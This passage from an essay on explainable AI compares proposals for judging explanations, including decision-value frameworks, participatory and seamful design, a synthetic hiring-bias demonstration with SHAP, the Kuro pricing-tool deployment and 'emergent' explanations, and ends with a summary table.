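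- Whether the bank has the wrong number of missed payments. Somebody can check this, so the framework applies. Her decision is whether to ask for the check.
- Whether she would have repaid the loan. The bank never lent her the money, so it has no record of the answer.
- Whether it was fair to count her postcode. No dataset contains the answer. A court or regulator has to decide it.

The utility function is also a problem because the bank and the applicant value the same loan differently. When the stakes are unclear, Guo and colleagues partly address this by calculating the gain for every threshold at which a person might switch from one action to the other, and reporting the lowest gain. This would help two physicians who disagree about how bad an unnecessary biopsy is, but not two people who disagree about whether a refusal was wrong.

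The proof about ideal reasoners doesn't apply to every contested decision either. It assumes that the inputs and prediction determine the explanation, but an applicant may want to know which formula the bank uses. In the postcode example, Shapley values with independent replacement differed between two lenders whose scores always matched, so even a perfect reasoner could learn something new from those values.

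The same seems true of another demonstration by Guo and colleagues, in which the question was whether a model's training data had included toxic comments. The explanations came from inside the model, so they could depend on the answer in a way that the inputs and prediction did not. (A language model played the human auditor, and the explanations raised its accuracy by at most 4 points.)

The framework also gives full marks to false explanations that improve decisions, like those of Jacovi and Goldberg's invented text classifier.

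### Bringing in the people affected

Hancox-Li and Kumar want explanations that serve a particular audience in a particular setting. They would start with the people who have the least power over a system, such as those whose health care or housing an algorithm allocates, and have them help design the explanations. An explanation would succeed if it served its purpose in that setting without causing unintended harm. This approach allows for research with the groups an algorithm disadvantages, whereas user studies usually recruit whoever is available.

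They also recommend "seamful" design, which deliberately shows the gaps and joins in a system. A normal bar chart gives each feature its own bar, even if the features are so closely related that the division between them is nearly arbitrary. A seamful chart might blur the bars of correlated features or put several explanations side by side. For the lender whose postcode column always matches income, it could show the division of 5 and 0 next to that of 2.5 and 2.5, with the assumption behind each.

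This might stop people from trusting one chart too much, but Hancox-Li and Kumar do not test it, and other evidence gives some reason to doubt it. People shown conflicting explanations by Krishna and colleagues mostly just picked SHAP. Some of the suggestions also seem unsuitable for applicants. One example that Hancox-Li and Kumar mention used the changing shape of a plant to show the categories of a person's email and invite reflection, but an applicant with a few weeks to appeal against a refusal wants to know what the bank did.

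Interactive explanation has more support. Most explanation methods return a fixed chart that the user cannot change. Gamut, a research system from 2019, let people explore a generalized additive model through an interactive display. Hancox-Li and Kumar report that users found it helpful and wanted to try it on their own data. They also propose letting users design the explanation methods themselves. The Gamut result is encouraging, but it concerns a readable model and users' opinions of the tool. The meals experiment showed that people's preferences can be a poor predictor of their performance.

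### A bias against ten applicants

In *Ameliorating Algorithmic Bias, or Why Explainable AI Needs Feminist Philosophy*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue that technical experts can't reliably detect bias on their own. They created synthetic hiring data for 120 applicants, with five features each, and trained a neural network on it. The network rejected all ten Black women, although they were on average as qualified as everyone else and the average rejection rate was 72%. It treated Black men, white men and white women neutrally. When the researchers ran SHAP and averaged the size of each feature's attributions over all applicants, as analysts often do, race and gender appeared to play only a minor part.

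A simplified version shows how this happens. Suppose a model subtracts 10 points from Black women and does nothing to anyone else. The exact Shapley values are:

| Applicants | Number | Share for gender | Share for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 10 | −2.9 | −6.3 |
| Black men | 10 | +2.9 | −2.1 |
| White women | 50 | −0.4 | +1.3 |
| White men | 50 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Average size, ignoring signs | 120 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

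Ten people lose 10 points each, but the summary chart shows 0.8 and 1.4. If experience and night shifts have large averages, an analyst could easily dismiss the 0.8 and 1.4 as noise.

Huang and colleagues also blame SHAP itself, saying it underestimates biases that depend on a combination of features. The table gives that claim little support, since a Black woman's two shares add up to −9.2, nearly the whole penalty. The shares don't show that the penalty depends on the combination, but most of the problem comes from averaging.

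An analyst could have found the bias without any explanation method by comparing rejection rates for Black women with those for everyone else, but she would have had to think of that comparison. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs to check, and some will look suspicious by chance. Huang and colleagues argue that people who have suffered from a bias are more likely to know where to look. They recount a lawsuit over General Motors' dismissal of the Black women at its St. Louis assembly plant in 1974. The judge saw no discrimination because the company still employed white women and Black men.

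Huang and colleagues want a wide range of stakeholders to help detect and interpret biases, and researchers to choose methods that suit the bias they are looking for. This approach would succeed if it found harmful biases that specialists miss. Their experiment showed specialists missing a bias, but no stakeholders took part, so it provides no evidence that stakeholders would have found it.

### Why the sellers ignored Kuro

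The best evidence for widening the problem is a case in *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023). A large technology firm spent $5 million on a system, which the paper calls Kuro, to recommend prices to its sales staff. Kuro was 90% accurate, and it displayed its confidence and the three most important features with each recommendation. Only 10% of the sellers used it, and only 2% of those found it useful.

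The researchers compared what the technology could do with what the sellers needed, a process they call charting the gap. On the technical side, they examined the data, the model and its explanations. On the social side, they examined trust, whether sellers could act on an explanation, and conflicts with company norms. Junior sellers considered Kuro, which recommended prices, "godlike" and avoided it because they didn't feel able to disagree with it. Senior sellers thought they knew better than Kuro. Anyone who overrode a recommendation faced audits, and nobody had told new staff how far they could depart from the recommended prices.

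The sellers wanted to see how their colleagues had handled Kuro's advice. The team started with a shared spreadsheet in which sellers recorded borderline recommendations, what they had done, and a tweet-length reason. The spreadsheet had more than 400 entries within a week, and engagement with Kuro rose to 42%. Engagement reached 87% after engineers built the same information into the system.

This is a real deployment with a large effect, and a better attribution method would probably not have achieved it. But the before-and-after comparison had no control group, so the year of interviews and workshops may have persuaded the sellers by itself. Engagement is also a weak measure of success, because sellers could use Kuro more while setting worse prices. Ehsan and colleagues report that sellers said they understood Kuro better, but the case study includes no measure of whether they sold more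 or priced more accurately.

In a second case, clinicians discussed a prototype that analysed patients' social media posts. They worried about liability if the tool showed a patient getting worse and they could not act. The researchers suggest changes for later versions, such as a record of how colleagues had used the tool's output. Researchers could build on both cases by studying changes to how a model is used, including who may overrule it and who sees the reasons.

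### Explanations that arise in use

In *Emergent, not Immanent*, Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) propose the most radical redefinition. They argue that explanations arise from the model, the explanation method, the person and the setting together, and reject the assumption that an explanation lies inside a model until somebody extracts it. They take this view from Karen Barad, whose philosophy builds on Haraway and on quantum physics, where what an experimenter observes depends on the apparatus.

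One example from Morreale and colleagues is a group of features that researchers found in a language model and labelled "Michael Jordan". Some of those features responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners. Morreale and colleagues conclude that people impose such labels when they interpret features. They want interfaces that show several interpretations and how each came about.

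Morreale and colleagues sketch an interface for a system that generates music from text. A developer who wants to know what the system has learned about "sacred" music asks for a string quartet for a sacred ceremony. She then replaces "sacred" with "religious", or removes one region's music from the training data, and several users comment on the differences. They might find that organs and choirs appear only when the training data include that region's music. Users succeed if they develop an interpretation by making such comparisons. Nobody has evaluated the interface, and Morreale and colleagues describe their work as mainly conceptual.

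The modest version of their claim is right, because the attributions in the postcode example depend on both the model and somebody's choice about missing features. The stronger version makes it hard to say how an explanation could be wrong. The saliency maps that hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the network's weights were bad explanations of what it had learned, however users interpreted them. The music example is also less radical than the theory, because whether organs disappear along with one region's recordings is a fact about the system, and other people could repeat the experiment.

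### Participation without power

Hancox-Li and Kumar concede that participation is not a cure-all, citing *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, a 2020 paper by Mona Sloane and colleagues. Participation can become token. For example, a bank could invite rejected applicants to comment on the wording of its charts but refuse to discuss its lending limit, then advertise the charts as designed with the community.

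Even the Kuro project shows how easily people are overlooked. Ehsan and colleagues held two workshops to decide what their framework should cover, each with 28 engineers, data scientists, managers, vice-presidents and user researchers. No sellers are listed among the participants, although the project was about why sellers ignored the tool. Sellers took part in interviews and later design sessions. The clients who would pay Kuro's prices appear not to have been involved.

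But participants did change the project. Workshop participants rejected the researchers' questionnaires, and the team switched to documents the company already used. Sellers added a voting system to the spreadsheet. A fair test of participation is whether participants can change the plan, especially what counts as success. By that test, the sellers had some power and the clients had none. Morreale and colleagues make the related point that transparency does little for people who cannot make a claim or get a remedy.

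### What abstraction is good for

Wider definitions also make results harder to compare across settings, a cost that Hancox-Li and Kumar accepted in the dispute over benchmarks.

The decision framework offers a partial answer because it lets researchers report what share of the attainable gain an explanation delivered. For the fake hotel reviews, highlighting words with LIME delivered about a fifth. Another team could report the same kind of figure for loans or biopsies, using its own measure of utility. The figures would be roughly comparable, but only for tasks with a known right answer.

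A more basic objection is that every general method has to leave things out. Integrated Gradients exposed a design fault in a chemistry network and undesirable learned behaviour in a question classifier. The same formula worked for both because it contains nothing specific to molecules or questions. A method built around one bank's appeals procedure might serve its applicants very well and be useless at another bank. Abstraction also makes proofs possible and lets a small team produce something that thousands of people can use. If researchers had waited until they understood every setting, these tools would not exist.

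Those who want to widen the problem mostly accept this. Hancox-Li and Kumar say that explaining a formally defined algorithm requires some formalism, and ask researchers to state what a formal framework leaves out. Huang and colleagues accept that an explanation must simplify, and conclude that each method will detect some biases and miss others. On this view, a general method is only one component, and someone who knows the setting has to check that it answers the questions people there are asking.

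Sharpening and widening the problem work best together. A team that only sharpens it may get a precise answer to a question that doesn't matter to users. The sellers' complaints showed what Kuro's explanations were missing. But a team that only widens the problem may never learn whether it helped, and a decision task with a measured outcome could have shown whether the remedy improved the sellers' prices.

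| Proposal | Subject and audience | Success | Evidence so far | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist (Moshkovitz and colleagues) | Whatever a paper specifies, for the users it names | Claims survive tests that fit the aim | Existing work meets each point separately | Whether the aim is the right one |
| Causal questions (Karimi) | Data, a model or a decision, at a level that suits the person asking | Agreement with the true causal model | Theorems | Questions of fairness |
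| Value for decisions (Guo and colleagues) | A prediction, for someone who must act on it | Better decisions | Two reanalysed experiments, one simulated audit | Disputes with no known right answer |
| Participation, seamful displays, interaction (Hancox-Li and Kumar) | An output in its setting, for different audiences | The explanation does its job there | Users liked Gamut; the displays are proposals | A way to compare results |
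| Detecting bias with stakeholders (Huang and colleagues) | A system's biases, for the people affected and those who audit it | Finding biases that experts miss | One constructed example, without stakeholders | Proof that stakeholders would find them |
| Charting the gap (Ehsan and colleagues) | Advice and how colleagues used it, for staff | Staff can act on the explanation | Engagement with one tool rose from 10% to 87% | Quality of decisions, and people outside the firm |
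| Explanations that arise in use (Morreale and colleagues) | Several interpretations of a model, for people exploring it | Users develop interpretations by comparison | A speculative interface | A way to tell when an interpretation is wrong |
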